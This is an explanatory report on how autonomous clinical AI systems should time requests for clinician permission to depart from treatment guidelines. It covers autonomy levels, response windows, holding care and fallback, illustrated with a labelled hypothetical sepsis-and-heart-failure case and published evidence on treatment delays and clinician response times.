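# When a clinical system should ask to depart from guidelines, and how long it should wait for an answer

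## What does it mean for a clinical system to ask permission to leave a guideline?

An autonomous clinical system is software that carries out steps in a patient's care by itself, such as renewing a prescription, starting a drug or changing the rate of an infusion. Its operators limit it with written rules, usually drawn from the guidelines doctors and nurses follow. Those rules fit most patients. When the system's assessment of a patient points to a treatment outside the rules, a clinician may have to authorise it, and that clinician may be asleep, in theatre or busy with someone sicker. The system's designers therefore have to decide beforehand how early it should send the request, how long it should wait for an answer, what care the patient gets in the meantime, and what happens if nobody replies.

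Researchers have tested very little of this on autonomous clinical AI, partly because few such systems have existed. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. They found that healthcare products marketed as "agentic", meaning able to plan and act over several steps, worked under near-total human oversight. That has begun to change. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three new pilots in the state could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Most measurements relevant to timing still come from human clinicians, ambulance crews and simpler devices.

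### Guidelines, protocols and standing orders

A guideline is a set of recommendations that an expert panel writes for a whole class of patients. A protocol turns recommendations into definite steps for one hospital or service, such as which drug to give, at what dose, and what to check an hour later. A standing order is advance written permission to carry out a treatment under stated conditions, so a nurse can give a drug without ringing a doctor first. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lets hospital staff give drugs on printed or electronic standing orders only if the orders meet certain conditions. Medical staff, nursing and pharmacy must all approve the orders, which must be based on nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.

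Guidelines are less binding than the word might suggest. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign publishes the main international guideline on sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. The current edition, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), labels each graded recommendation "strong" or "conditional". A strong recommendation means that nearly every patient in the situation should get the treatment. A conditional one means that most patients would want it but a substantial proportion would not, and the panel warns that these recommendations are less suited to rigid performance targets and enforcement.

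That warning matters for software because a hospital that codes a conditional recommendation as a fixed limit makes it stricter than the panel did. Its system will then need permission for decisions the panel would regard as ordinary clinical judgement.

A departure is an action or deliberate omission that the guideline or protocol governing the system does not allow, whether or not it is wise. People who run clinical trials need to know how often staff depart from the protocol, and why. *Protocol adherence for continuously titrated interventions in randomized trials* draws on a classification by Ellis and colleagues, who separated erratic adherence, unwitting non-adherence and "intelligent non-adherence". It also distinguishes deviations with a clinical justification from those without one, and only the latter are usefully called errors.

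A raw count of departures mixes all of these together. In AIRWAYS-2, a large British trial of airway devices for cardiac arrest, 870 cases (9.4%) involved a protocol deviation, according to *Research paramedics’ observations regarding the challenges and strategies employed*. Trainers had told the paramedics they could deviate in a patient's best interests. But the count also included patients whom the wrong paramedic had enrolled or treated, and some paramedics reported that they had not challenged a more senior clinician who wanted to manage the airway. The 9.4% figure is therefore almost no help in judging how many of those decisions were good ones.

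A deliberate, reasoned departure can still be wrong. *Reality rarely looks like the guidelines*, an interview study of hospital physicians treating war wounds, describes doctors who knowingly departed from the protocol, sometimes for medical reasons and sometimes to keep a good relationship with the patient. Some of those choices could promote infection and antibiotic resistance. Someone other than the person or system proposing the departure may need to review the reasons.

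### Permission for one case, permission in advance, and review afterwards

Authorisation is permission from a clinician entitled to give it, either for one case or in advance for a described class of cases. A standing order is an advance authorisation. It causes no delay at the bedside because permission has already been given, but the clinician who signed it has never seen the patient. Permission for one case requires a clinician to look at the patient's actual situation while the patient waits.

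People often use "human in the loop" for both authorisation and review afterwards, but the two are different. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter on governing AI in academic medical centres, requires a clinician to explicitly approve each clinical order and each change to a medication list before it takes effect. Under its scheme, staff can review a log later instead only where they can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve one by one, and a reliable mechanism catches anomalies. A draft Utah law of November 2026 is similar. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" under the draft would not include checking an output after it has reached the patient, or letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it.

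That last arrangement has a long history. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which separates a machine that acts if the user approves (level 5) from one that gives the user a limited time to veto (level 6). Both let a human stop the action, but if nobody answers, the level 5 machine does nothing and the level 6 machine goes ahead. A design that says only "the clinician has ten minutes to respond" could describe either machine, because it doesn't specify what happens if the clinician misses the request.

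(Approval can also be empty. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of a clinician who approves an order in under five seconds: technically in the loop, and exercising no real oversight. A fast answer and a considered answer may pull against each other, which is awkward for anyone who measures the timing of requests alone.)

### Where the timing problem arises

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a five-level gradient of clinical autonomy. The level names below come from the article; the examples, all about intravenous fluid, are only illustrations.

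| Level | Name | With intravenous fluid, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays blood pressure and past heart scans |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a volume, and a clinician writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares an order that can run at once, and a clinician approves it for this patient before it does |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It runs and adjusts the infusion within set limits, with no approval for the individual case |
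| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's fluids over time and revises its own plan as the patient changes |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the system becomes able to prepare an action ready for execution, but a clinician must still give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before its release. At A3, the action no longer needs that authorisation at the time.

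The gradient classifies a pairing of task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can sit at several levels. A system might run at A3 when it gives fluid within the hospital's protocol and at A2 when it proposes to give less than the protocol requires. The software and the pump are the same in both cases, but the system's authority differs. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the general point that a highly capable system may have little delegated authority if a clinician has to approve its actions before it carries them out.

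The timing problem arises when a system that is already treating a patient reaches an action that it could carry out immediately but has no authority for. At A0 and A1, a clinician has to act anyway, so the clinician sets the pace of care. At A3, the system doesn't have to wait for anyone if the action is inside its limits. Liu and Liu also propose controls that would withhold, downgrade or suspend actions when the conditions supporting them fail, and a downgrade from A3 to A2 could create the same problem halfway through a treatment. They illustrate their proposal with documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, but they don't claim to show that delegated action is safe, and they regard staying at A1 or A2 as perfectly acceptable.

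One way around the problem is to sort cases before anyone starts work on them. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose assigning each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or both together, according to the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, how confident the AI is, and the known weaknesses of machine and human. Their worked example is a tool that reads bowel biopsies, and a biopsy slide doesn't change during an hour in a queue. Jia and colleagues say their method suits intensive care less well, because patients there vary so much and need adjustments in real time. A patient's condition can change enough within twenty minutes that a case assigned to the AI alone no longer belongs there.

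### The timeline of a request

The need for a departure arises, perhaps when a test result comes back or when the system finds an old diagnosis in the record. The system sends a request, someone sees it and decides, and the system or a nurse then carries out the action. At some point in this sequence, acting would no longer help, whether or not anyone has answered.

A doctor may see a request long before deciding it, for example by tapping "acknowledge" to silence an alert and then going back to another patient. Acknowledging a request also doesn't prove takeover, a separate event in which a clinician has understood the state of the case and accepted responsibility for it. The answer time is the time from sending the request to receiving a decision. It varies from one request to the next, so a designer has to describe it with a probability distribution rather than a single figure.

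An answer must also arrive early enough to act on. If a nurse needs five minutes to change an infusion, the answer must come at least five minutes before the change would be too late. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* lists acting on stale data, when the patient has changed since the software read the record, among the ways such systems fail. Permission can go stale in the same way while a request is open, since an approval that arrives after forty minutes responds to a description of the patient that is forty minutes old.

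The designer has four choices to make on this line.

Lead time is the time between sending the request and the last moment at which an answer can still change the patient's care usefully. The illness and the treatment largely fix when that last moment falls, so the designer's main control is over when the request goes out. (A related quantity, the recovery margin, is the remaining opportunity to correct the patient's course before acceptable corrections run out.)

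The response window is how long the system waits for an answer before it moves to its next step, such as trying another doctor. It should usually be shorter than the lead time. If both are an hour and nobody answers, there is no time left to try anyone else.

Holding care is what the system does for the patient between the request and the answer. Fallback is what it does if the response window closes with no answer. The two can be identical, as when the system carries on as before, but someone should have chosen that deliberately, because treatment that is tolerable for ten minutes may be a bad plan for the night.

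These choices depend on one another, holding care and lead time especially, and a worked case shows how.

### A patient with sepsis and severe heart failure

The patient and times in this example are invented. The patient weighs 80 kg, is 1.7 m tall, and arrives at hospital with sepsis and low blood pressure. The patient also has severe heart failure, so the heart pumps weakly and extra fluid can back up into the lungs. The hospital lets an AI system run the initial infusion under a sepsis protocol that the hospital copied from the guideline.

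The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) currently suggest giving "at least 30 mL/kg of IV crystalloid in the first 3 hr" to adults who have septic shock or whose sepsis has left their tissues short of blood flow. Crystalloid is a solution of salts in water, and a patient of this size would get at least 2.4 litres. The recommendation is conditional, and the panel rates the evidence as low-certainty. Accompanying remarks tell clinicians to consider the individual patient when choosing the volume and to reassess often to avoid giving too little or too much. A later recommendation, for patients who still have poor blood flow after the 30 mL/kg, mentions heart failure by name.

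So a doctor who gave this patient less could fairly claim to be working within the guideline. The AI system can't, because the hospital's protocol has turned "suggest at least" into a floor. It proposes 1.2 litres over the three hours, half the standard volume, with frequent checks. That is a departure, by omission, and a clinician has to authorise it. (The figure of 1.2 litres makes the arithmetic easy. It is not a clinical recommendation.)

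It is far from obvious that the system would be right. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which emergency patients who did not get 30 mL/kg within three hours had higher odds of dying in hospital, as did those among them with heart failure. In another observational study, of 612 American hospitals, patients who received a moderate volume (typically about 4 litres) had a lower risk of death than those who received very little (about 1.6 litres) or a great deal (about 6.1 litres). The panel adds that harm from fluid generally appears at much larger volumes, above roughly 50 mL/kg, or 4 litres for this patient.

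However, no prospective study has compared different starting volumes. Doctors may also have given less fluid to patients who were already doing badly, which would make small volumes look worse than they are. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, drawing on much the same literature, suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg, making the American-European minimum a maximum. A patient with severe heart failure may also not resemble the average heart failure patient in a hospital database. The system has to ask because a competent clinician could either grant or refuse this request.

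At minute 0 the system recognises the poor blood flow and starts fluid at the standard rate, which is 2.4 litres spread evenly over three hours, or 800 mL an hour. At minute 10 it finds the heart failure in the record and sends its request. If the rate doesn't change, the patient will have had 1.2 litres by minute 90, and after that nobody can grant the request as sent. If changing the infusion takes five minutes, the answer must arrive by minute 85, which gives a lead time of 75 minutes from the request.

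An answer after that deadline can still help. A "yes" at minute 120, when 1.6 litres have gone in, can spare the patient the remaining 0.8. The harm that builds up while the decision is unmade is called the wait cost, written W(t). The deadline also depends on the treatment. If the fluid runs at twice the rate, the patient reaches 1.2 litres at minute 45 and the lead time shrinks to 30 minutes.

Following the guideline while waiting is therefore also an action with its own risks. It may well be the right one, but every minute adds another 13 mL of fluid that the patient may not be able to handle and that cannot be removed quickly. Stopping the infusion is risky too, because the patient's organs are short of blood and the panel says treatment should begin immediately. The system could instead run the infusion at 400 mL an hour for the first hour. The patient would then have received 0.4 litres,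 and could still receive the full 2.4 by the end of hour three if the rate rose to a litre an hour. The system could then act on either answer for longer, but the patient would get less fluid in the first hour, when a patient in shock may need it most.

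## How fast does delay do harm, and how fast do clinicians answer?

To set a sensible timing rule, the hospital treating the sepsis patient would need to know how much each extra minute without a decision harms the patient and how long its doctors take to decide. Researchers have measured versions of both, usually for other purposes. Studies of harm measure the delay before treatment, which includes much more than waiting for permission, since someone also has to notice the illness and fetch the drug. Studies of response times often measure how long clinicians take to reach a step before the decision, such as opening a message.

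### Minutes, hours and months

Cardiac arrest is the steepest case. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting survival from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, fitted an equation to 1,667 arrests in King County, Washington. In all of them the heart had gone into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that an electric shock can correct. The equation was:

survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × (minutes to CPR) − 1.1 × (minutes to first shock) − 2.1 × (minutes to advanced care)

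If nobody helps, all three clocks run. The chance of survival then falls by 5.5 percentage points a minute and reaches zero after about twelve minutes. Once a bystander starts CPR, the first clock stops and the loss slows to 3.2 points a minute. So the wait cost depends on the holding care, even in the most urgent emergency there is. (The steadiness of the loss is partly an artefact. A linear regression can only return a constant loss per minute, whatever the true shape.)

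In stroke, the benefit of treatment shrinks within hours. Emberson, Lees and colleagues (2014) pooled data on 6,756 patients from nine randomised trials of alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. Among patients who entered the trials within three hours of their first symptoms, 32.9% of those who got the drug recovered with little or no disability, against 23.1% of the controls, a gap of 9.8 percentage points. The gap was 5.2 points for patients who entered between three and four and a half hours. For those who entered later it was 2.0 points, which is compatible with no benefit.

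This is better evidence than most studies of delay offer, because the trials randomised the drug, so each gap is a fair comparison. But they did not randomise the delay, so patients who arrived late may have differed in other ways from those who arrived early.

The deadline applies only to the drug, and other decisions about a stroke can have different deadlines. *Video support for prehospital stroke consultation* (Candefjord, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2024) describes a second treatment, thrombectomy, in which a specialist pulls the clot out mechanically. In Sweden only university hospitals offer it, so ambulance crews within 45 minutes of the regional stroke centre phone a neurologist about patients with more severe symptoms to ask whether to bypass the local hospital. If the answer comes after the ambulance has reached the local hospital, it is too late for that decision, even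 if there is still time to give the drug.

Uncontrolled blood pressure does harm over months. Xu, Goldberg and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal systolic blood pressure target, time to intensification, and time to follow-up*, studied the records of 88,756 British adults with hypertension. Patients whose doctors strengthened treatment between 1.4 and 4.7 months after a high reading had a 12% higher rate of acute cardiovascular events or death than patients whose doctors did so within 1.4 months. Patients whose treatment changes late may also be more likely to miss appointments and skip tablets, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove that effect, but there is little doubt about the time scale. If a system identifies a reason at 2 a.m. to exceed a dose limit for ordinary hypertension, waiting until 9 a.m. to ask adds almost no risk.

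### Sepsis, where the shape is in dispute

Most of the hard cases for a designer lie between those extremes. Antibiotics for sepsis are the most studied of them, but the results conflict. Watkins, an infectious-disease physician, summarises a retrospective cohort in which every hour of delay raised the risk of septic shock by 4%. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis* found no association between early treatment and survival. That study enrolled patients prospectively and used a propensity score, a method that compares people who were about equally likely to get early treatment. It reports that its sample was too small to rule out a benefit.

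*The association between antibiotic delay intervals and hospital mortality* (2021) is more useful here because it splits the delay in two. Recognition delay, from triage to the doctor's order, had a median of 2.7 hours. Administration delay, from the order to the infusion, had a median of 0.6 hours. Mortality rose with longer delays of both kinds, but the difference from patients with no delay was not statistically significant for recognition delays of up to 6 hours or administration delays of up to 1.5 hours.

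A non-significant result doesn't rule out harm. Still, the split shows that the wait for permission can be short compared with other delays. If software recognised sepsis ten minutes after triage and then waited twenty minutes for a doctor, the patient would have an order more than two hours earlier than the median patient in that study.

The clearest evidence that the relation between antibiotic delay and death changes after a certain point comes from children. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* (Lane, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,515 children whose sepsis was recognised within an hour of arrival at one of 51 American hospitals. The relation changed at 330 minutes, after which the odds of dying from sepsis within three days multiplied by 2.44 for every further half hour of delay.

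Very little data supports this alarming slope. Only 351 children waited 330 minutes or longer, and four of them died within three days. The study also left out children who got antibiotics more than seven hours after arrival, so the rising part of the curve spans just an hour and a half. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.28 to 4.62. It would be reasonable to conclude that very long delays are dangerous, but not to set a timer at 330 minutes on this evidence.

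The flat part of the curve may also be misleading. Doctors treat the patients who look sickest first, which makes fast treatment look harmful and delay look safe. In the group with bacteria in their blood, the children who got antibiotics within 90 minutes stayed in hospital longer, and more of them needed drugs to support their circulation, than those treated later. It is implausible that the early antibiotics caused this. Confounding can also make delay look more harmful than it is, when patients with vague symptoms are treated late and do badly for reasons related to those symptoms rather than the delay.

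In *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, Pak, Young and colleagues identify four practices behind the influential claim that every hour counts: adjusting for few patient characteristics, including patients with very long delays, combining sepsis with septic shock, and using linear models that assume each hour does equal harm. To see how much these choices matter, they assembled records of 104,248 adults with suspected infection at five hospitals.

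The last two habits are the easiest for a designer to copy by accident. A designer could easily read "4% per hour" as meaning that the first hour of delay does as much harm as the sixth, and that delay harms a patient in shock no more than one who is merely feverish. Guideline panels treat those patients differently. The paediatric recommendations that Lane and colleagues cite allow one hour from recognition for septic shock and three hours for sepsis with organ dysfunction but no shock.

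All these curves describe delay to the standard treatment in the average patient, but a system asks for a departure because it thinks its patient is not average. Better statistics won't fix this mismatch. For the patient with sepsis and heart failure, the designer needs to know how the harm from each extra 13 mL of fluid in a weak heart compares with the harm of withholding it, and nobody has measured that. A designer can take the time scale, and perhaps the general shape of the curve, from the published studies, but has to use clinical judgement to estimate how much waiting harms an unusual patient.

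### Why the median answer time misleads

Hospitals have timed how long clinicians take to respond to critical laboratory results, which are so abnormal that the patient may be in immediate danger. The largest recent dataset, reported in *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), covers all 53,639 critical results from 2023 with complete time records at a hospital in Nantong, China. The median time from sending a result to its first recorded acknowledgement was 35 seconds, and three-quarters of the results were acknowledged within 96 seconds.

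Acknowledgement took more than 15 minutes for 5.43% of results and more than an hour for 1.00%. The 95th percentile is therefore a little over 15 minutes, and the 99th is about 60 minutes, roughly a hundred times the median.

A single constant rate of acknowledgement can't explain this gap. With a median of 35 seconds, it would leave about one alert in 55 million open after 15 minutes, but in Nantong one in 18 was still open. Most alerts probably reach someone who is at a screen and free, while a minority reach someone who isn't, or reach nobody. An alert that has already waited is therefore more likely to remain unacknowledged. In Nantong, a new alert had a 1% chance of going more than an hour without acknowledgement, but once it had gone 15 minutes, the chance was 18% (536 of 2,914).

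Departments with almost the same median time could have very different rates of long delays, so ranking them by median would send urgent requests to the wrong places. The emergency department's median was 37 seconds and the respiratory ward's was 31, but 9.53% of the emergency department's results took longer than 15 minutes and 2.15% took longer than an hour, compared with 0.90% and none on the respiratory ward. The children's ward had the slowest median in the hospital, at 64 seconds, but one of the lowest rates of long delays.

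Clinicians can be slower by orders of magnitude in a hospital with weaker information systems. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* (Davids, Zemlin and Kruger, 2024) reports an audit of 2,451 critical results at Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town, where the laboratory mostly telephones the wards. Clinicians viewed 68.6% of the results on the computer system within 24 hours. The median viewing time ranged from 80 to 198 minutes between wards, but those medians exclude results that weren't viewed within 24 hours, and including them would raise the medians considerably.

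(An unviewed result is not always a neglected patient. Davids and colleagues reviewed 120 sets of notes and found no change of management in 68.3% of them. Doctors had often acted already, on a bedside blood test or on suspicion.)

Messages follow the same pattern, but researchers sometimes exclude the slowest responses before reporting their results. Small, Iturrate and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Health Record Messaging Patterns of Health Care Professionals in Inpatient Medicine*, found that 75.9% of secure chat messages at four New York hospitals got a response within five minutes, but they say staff should not use the chat for urgent matters. Madabhushi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Smartphone-Based Messaging on Interns and Nurses*, found that junior doctors in Boston read nurses' messages after a median of 35 seconds, but only after removing every message that took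 more than an hour to read, so that outliers would not skew the result. That was sensible for a study of workload, but someone setting a response window most needs to know about the messages they removed.

Outside hospital wards, "secure messaging" can instead mean a platform for patients' families. *Evaluation of a Secure Messaging System in the Care of Children* covers one for families of children with complex conditions, on which nurse practitioners took a median of 2 hours 36 minutes to reply and, in one case, 290 hours.

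| Channel | Interval timed | Typical | Slow end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical results, Nantong (He and colleagues) | Sending to first acknowledgement | Median 35 seconds | 5.4% over 15 minutes, 1.0% over an hour |
| Critical results, Cape Town (Davids and colleagues) | Notification to viewing on the system | Ward medians of 80 to 198 minutes, for results viewed within a day | 31.4% not viewed within a day |
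| Hospital chat, New York (Small and colleagues) | Message to response | 75.9% within 5 minutes | No upper percentile |
| Nurse-to-intern messages, Boston (Madabhushi and colleagues) | Delivery to reading | Median 35 seconds | Analysis leaves out anything over an hour |
| Complex paediatric care (*Evaluation of a Secure Messaging System in the Care of Children*) | Message to nurse practitioner's reply | Median 2 hours 36 minutes | 25.4% over 24 hours |

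Some answers are slow because the request goes to the wrong person. In the intensive care project behind *Push notifications for critical labs results*, most calls about critical results finished within ten minutes. Laboratory technicians blamed many of the slow ones on ringing the wrong clinician or getting no call back. In an earlier audit at Tygerberg, only 12.7% of critical results reached the treating clinician directly. The rest went to ward staff such as nurses or clerks, who then had to find the doctor.

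The doctor's location also matters. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Inpatient Care through Greater Patient–Doctor Contact under the Hospitalist Management Approach*, collected 8,435 slips on which nurses at 18 Korean facilities recorded how long a doctor took to respond to a call and resolve the issue. That interval is closer to the time to a decision than the time to an acknowledgement would be. Some wards had hospitalists, specialists who stay on or near the ward. Compared with hospitalists, other doctors had about four times the odds of taking more than 10 minutes and about five times the odds of taking more than 30. The wards were not randomised and the slips were handwritten, so the exact ratios may be off, but proximity very likely makes some difference.

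### Nights and weekends

Hospital staff expect answers to slow down at night, but there is limited evidence on this. The study by He and colleagues did not compare day and night shifts, which they list as a limitation. The most direct evidence is about treatment and comes from a 2023 cohort study by Ginestra and colleagues of ward patients who developed sepsis in hospital. According to a summary by Tran, a critical-care physician, the probability that a patient would start antibiotics was lowest at shift changes and declined gradually overnight compared with the day. If a system sends its request at a shift change, the outgoing doctor may be leaving and the incoming one may not yet know the patients.

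Replies could plausibly be slower at night because fewer interns are working. At the Boston hospital, 13 interns typically worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and two worked the night. Total message traffic peaked in the late morning, but messages per working intern peaked at 10 p.m. The evidence on weekends is weaker. Small and colleagues report that message volume was 36.3% higher on weekdays, but they don't compare response times, and the lower weekend volume could reflect either less work or fewer staff. A hospital would have to measure its own response times.

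### Calling a doctor from an ambulance

For decades, paramedics have worked under standing orders and telephoned or radioed a physician for permission to go beyond them. Their calls are the nearest human equivalent of a clinical system's request to depart from guidelines.

Rai, Tennyson and Marshall (2020) listened to all 519 recorded calls to one Massachusetts service in a year for *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls*. The conversations lasted 3.06 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.51, so some ran much longer. About a fifth of the calls came between 1 and 8 a.m. These times start once the physician is on the line, so the full answer time also includes the ringing, the search for whoever is on call, and any second attempt.

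Boyle, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured that earlier part in a simulated trial, *Feasibility and acceptability of pediatric expert teleconsultation during critical ambulance transports*. They randomised 24 teams, each with two paramedics and a remote paediatric emergency physician, to use either audio calls, as in usual care, or video. Each team treated an infant manikin during three 15-minute transports: one for cardiac arrest, one for respiratory failure and one for a prolonged seizure. All three cases were severe enough that state protocols called for contact with a physician.

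Paramedics tried to reach the physician in 51 transports. They connected within two attempts in 47 of them, and in 41 of those 47 they connected at the first attempt within 30 seconds. But the physicians were volunteers outside their clinical hours who knew that a call was coming. One doubted that a physician working a clinical shift could give full attention to both the shift and the video. Thirty seconds therefore shows how fast the equipment connects, and is close to a best case for how fast physicians answer.

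The larger delay came before paramedics tried to call. Usual-care paramedics attempted contact in 47% of transports (17 of 36), against 94% (34 of 36) with video. Those who did call made their first attempt after a mean of 8.6 minutes, more than halfway through the transport, compared with 2.6 minutes in the video group. Much of this difference must reflect instructions, because Boyle and colleagues told the video teams to call straight after assessing the patient and left the others to follow their usual protocol. The result is still encouraging, because a simple rule about when to ask moved the request forward by six minutes.

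Ten of the 19 usual-care transports with no attempt to call involved cardiopulmonary arrest. Each of the 12 usual-care teams had one arrest scenario, so if all ten came from that scenario, ten of the 12 teams went through it without calling. Two people doing compressions, ventilation and drugs are too busy to telephone. People may be least able to ask when the patient's condition is changing fastest. Software could still send a request at that point, but a nurse who had to relay or carry out the answer would have the same problem.

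Whether crews ask for a physician also depends on how much effort asking takes. *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies* (Kowark, Felzen and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Aachen, Germany, that randomised emergencies to either a physician who travelled to the scene or one whom paramedics could consult remotely at the push of a button. Paramedics decided that they needed no physician in 6.4% of cases when one was already on the way, and in 57.8% when they had to make the call. Random assignment had made the two groups of patients similar, so most of that gap must come from the arrangement. The remote arrangement did no detectable harm, with reviewers attributing one adverse event among its 1,544 patients to the group assignment. Dispatchers enrolled patients only when physicians were available in both arms, so the trial can't show what happens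 when nobody is free.

More asking means more work for the clinicians who answer. Physicians in the video arm of the paediatric trial rated their workload at a median of 74 on a 100-point scale, compared with 39 in the audio arm. In the Swedish stroke simulations, Candefjord and colleagues found that video consultation produced a more thorough assessment but a longer total time on scene than a comparison scenario without it, so the consultation itself adds to the delay.

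### Queues in remote monitoring

Remote monitoring sends readings from a patient's home, such as weight, blood pressure or oxygen level, to a clinical team. Most published response times for these readings are targets. AnsibleHealth, an American company, built an AI agent called Sentinel to sort the readings, and Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, evaluated it for the company on 500 historical readings. The target is contact with the patient within 60 minutes for a reading labelled "emergency" and within 24 hours for "urgent", and a review within 14 days for "monitor". The agent took 94.5 seconds per reading, but the test was offline, so it couldn't measure how long a busy team's patients would wait for a person to respond.

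Earlier trials show why the queue of alerts waiting for staff matters. In Tele-HF, a large trial of telephone monitoring for heart failure, the average patient generated 35 alerts needing staff contact over six months. A service with a thousand such patients would get about 190 a day. The monitoring did not significantly reduce readmissions or deaths. TIM-HF2, a later heart failure trial, staffed its monitoring centre with physicians around the clock and recorded 30% lower mortality. It changed much more than speed, including the structure of the response, so the whole benefit can't be credited to quick answers. Kim and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which mortality was lowest when staff intervened within a day of a change in vital signs, which gives a rough time scale for these patients.

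Their data suggest that answers that arrive on time may still be wrong. When they compared each clinician with the majority view of the others, individual clinicians recognised only 60.0% of the emergencies, while the agent recognised 97.5%. The clinicians don't normally work from prepared summaries, as they did here, but answering a machine's request about a patient they have never met would also differ from their normal work.

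### Acknowledging an alert and taking over a patient

Nearly all the fast figures above measure only the time to acknowledgement. He and colleagues state that their 35 seconds measures documentation, not treatment. Treatment can come much later. Davids and colleagues cite an older study by Kuperman and colleagues in which hospital patients with critical results waited a median of 2.5 hours for treatment, partly because the results did not reach the responsible clinician promptly.

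Even sending alerts directly to a dedicated response team may change little. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis sent a deterioration algorithm's alerts to the rapid response team for some patients and hid them for others. Of the 571 patients, 17.8% of the alert group and 18.2% of the control group were transferred to intensive care.

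In *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, a companion to their article on levels of autonomy, Liu and Liu (2026) count a takeover as complete only after the clinician has reconstructed the case. For the patient with sepsis and heart failure, the doctor would have to learn how much fluid has gone in, how fast it is still running, what the old heart scan showed, whether blood pressure has responded, and which checks are due. Some of that information will come from notes the software wrote, which may be wrong. Responsibility does not pass to the doctor until they have done this and accepted the case, so a system that treats a tap on "acknowledge" as an answer may stop looking for help too early.

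Liu and Liu propose measuring how long takeover takes through interruption-and-takeover testing, in which a tester stops the agent partway through a case and a clinician has to continue it. Some interruptions are random, to show how well handover works under ordinary conditions. Others happen when the recovery margin looks low or the agent's authority is close to the point where it should lapse, because a handover that ordinarily works may fail then.

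The clinician would get one of four sets of information: the patient's electronic record alone; the record plus the agent's raw history; the record plus a structured handover; or that same handover with extra support for following the patient's course. The structured handover borrows from I-PASS, a format hospital staff use to hand over patients to one another. It would state the aim of treatment, the patient's condition, what the agent has done, what is uncertain, and which tasks remain and when they are due.

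The tests would also separate cold takeover, by a clinician with no previous involvement, from warm takeover, by one who has taken part from time to time. This matters for timing because the two probably have different answer-time distributions. A night doctor covering several wards will usually be taking over cold. If cold takeover turned out to need fifteen minutes and warm takeover three, a hospital could gain twelve minutes of lead time by keeping one doctor loosely informed, with no faster messaging at all. (Those numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones.)

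Testers would record how long the clinician takes to accept responsibility after being interrupted, whether the clinician has reconstructed the case correctly and spotted the outstanding tasks, the workload, and the quality of the decisions that follow. Liu and Liu suggest comparing the results with handovers between human clinicians. Researchers on automated driving already measure how quickly and how well a driver takes back control, although a driver can look at the road, while a clinician has to piece together several hours of someone else's treatment from a record.

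Nobody has yet run these proposed tests. For now, a designer who uses a figure from the acknowledgement studies should treat it as a lower bound on the time to a considered decision. There is no good estimate of how much longer such a decision takes.

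## Which departures should set off a request?

When a system's plan departs from the protocol, it can ask a clinician or drop the plan and follow the protocol. Each request takes a clinician away from other work, so asking about every departure will delay the answers the system needs most. The designer has to write a trigger rule that specifies which departures are worth asking about.

### Six possible triggers

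Conflict with the protocol is the easiest trigger to program, because ordinary code can compare a proposed dose with a written limit. But a conflict may not matter to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, an evaluation of rule-based prescribing alerts, most alerts were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. The trigger also misses cases where the system follows a protocol in a situation the protocol's writers didn't anticipate, because its plan then matches the protocol.

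High stakes are a better guide to which departures matter. Jia and colleagues argue that a critical decision needs a human even when the AI is confident. But nearly every decision in intensive care is high-stakes, so this trigger would set off requests constantly. It would also miss small departures that add up, such as skipping one blood test for each of a thousand patients.

Low confidence is the usual trigger in research on dividing cases between AI and clinicians. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that correct classifications tend to have higher confidence scores than mistakes. But neural networks are also prone to overconfidence, and a low-confidence trigger misses mistakes made with high confidence.

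Combining confidence with stakes doesn't remove this problem. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026), a conceptual framework for clinical decision software, proposes multiplying the system's uncertainty by the risk of the decision and deferring to a human when the product passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a decision has a risk of 10. If the system estimates its uncertainty at 0.05, the score is 0.5 and it goes ahead. If the correct figure was 0.3, the score should have been 3 and a doctor should have seen the case.

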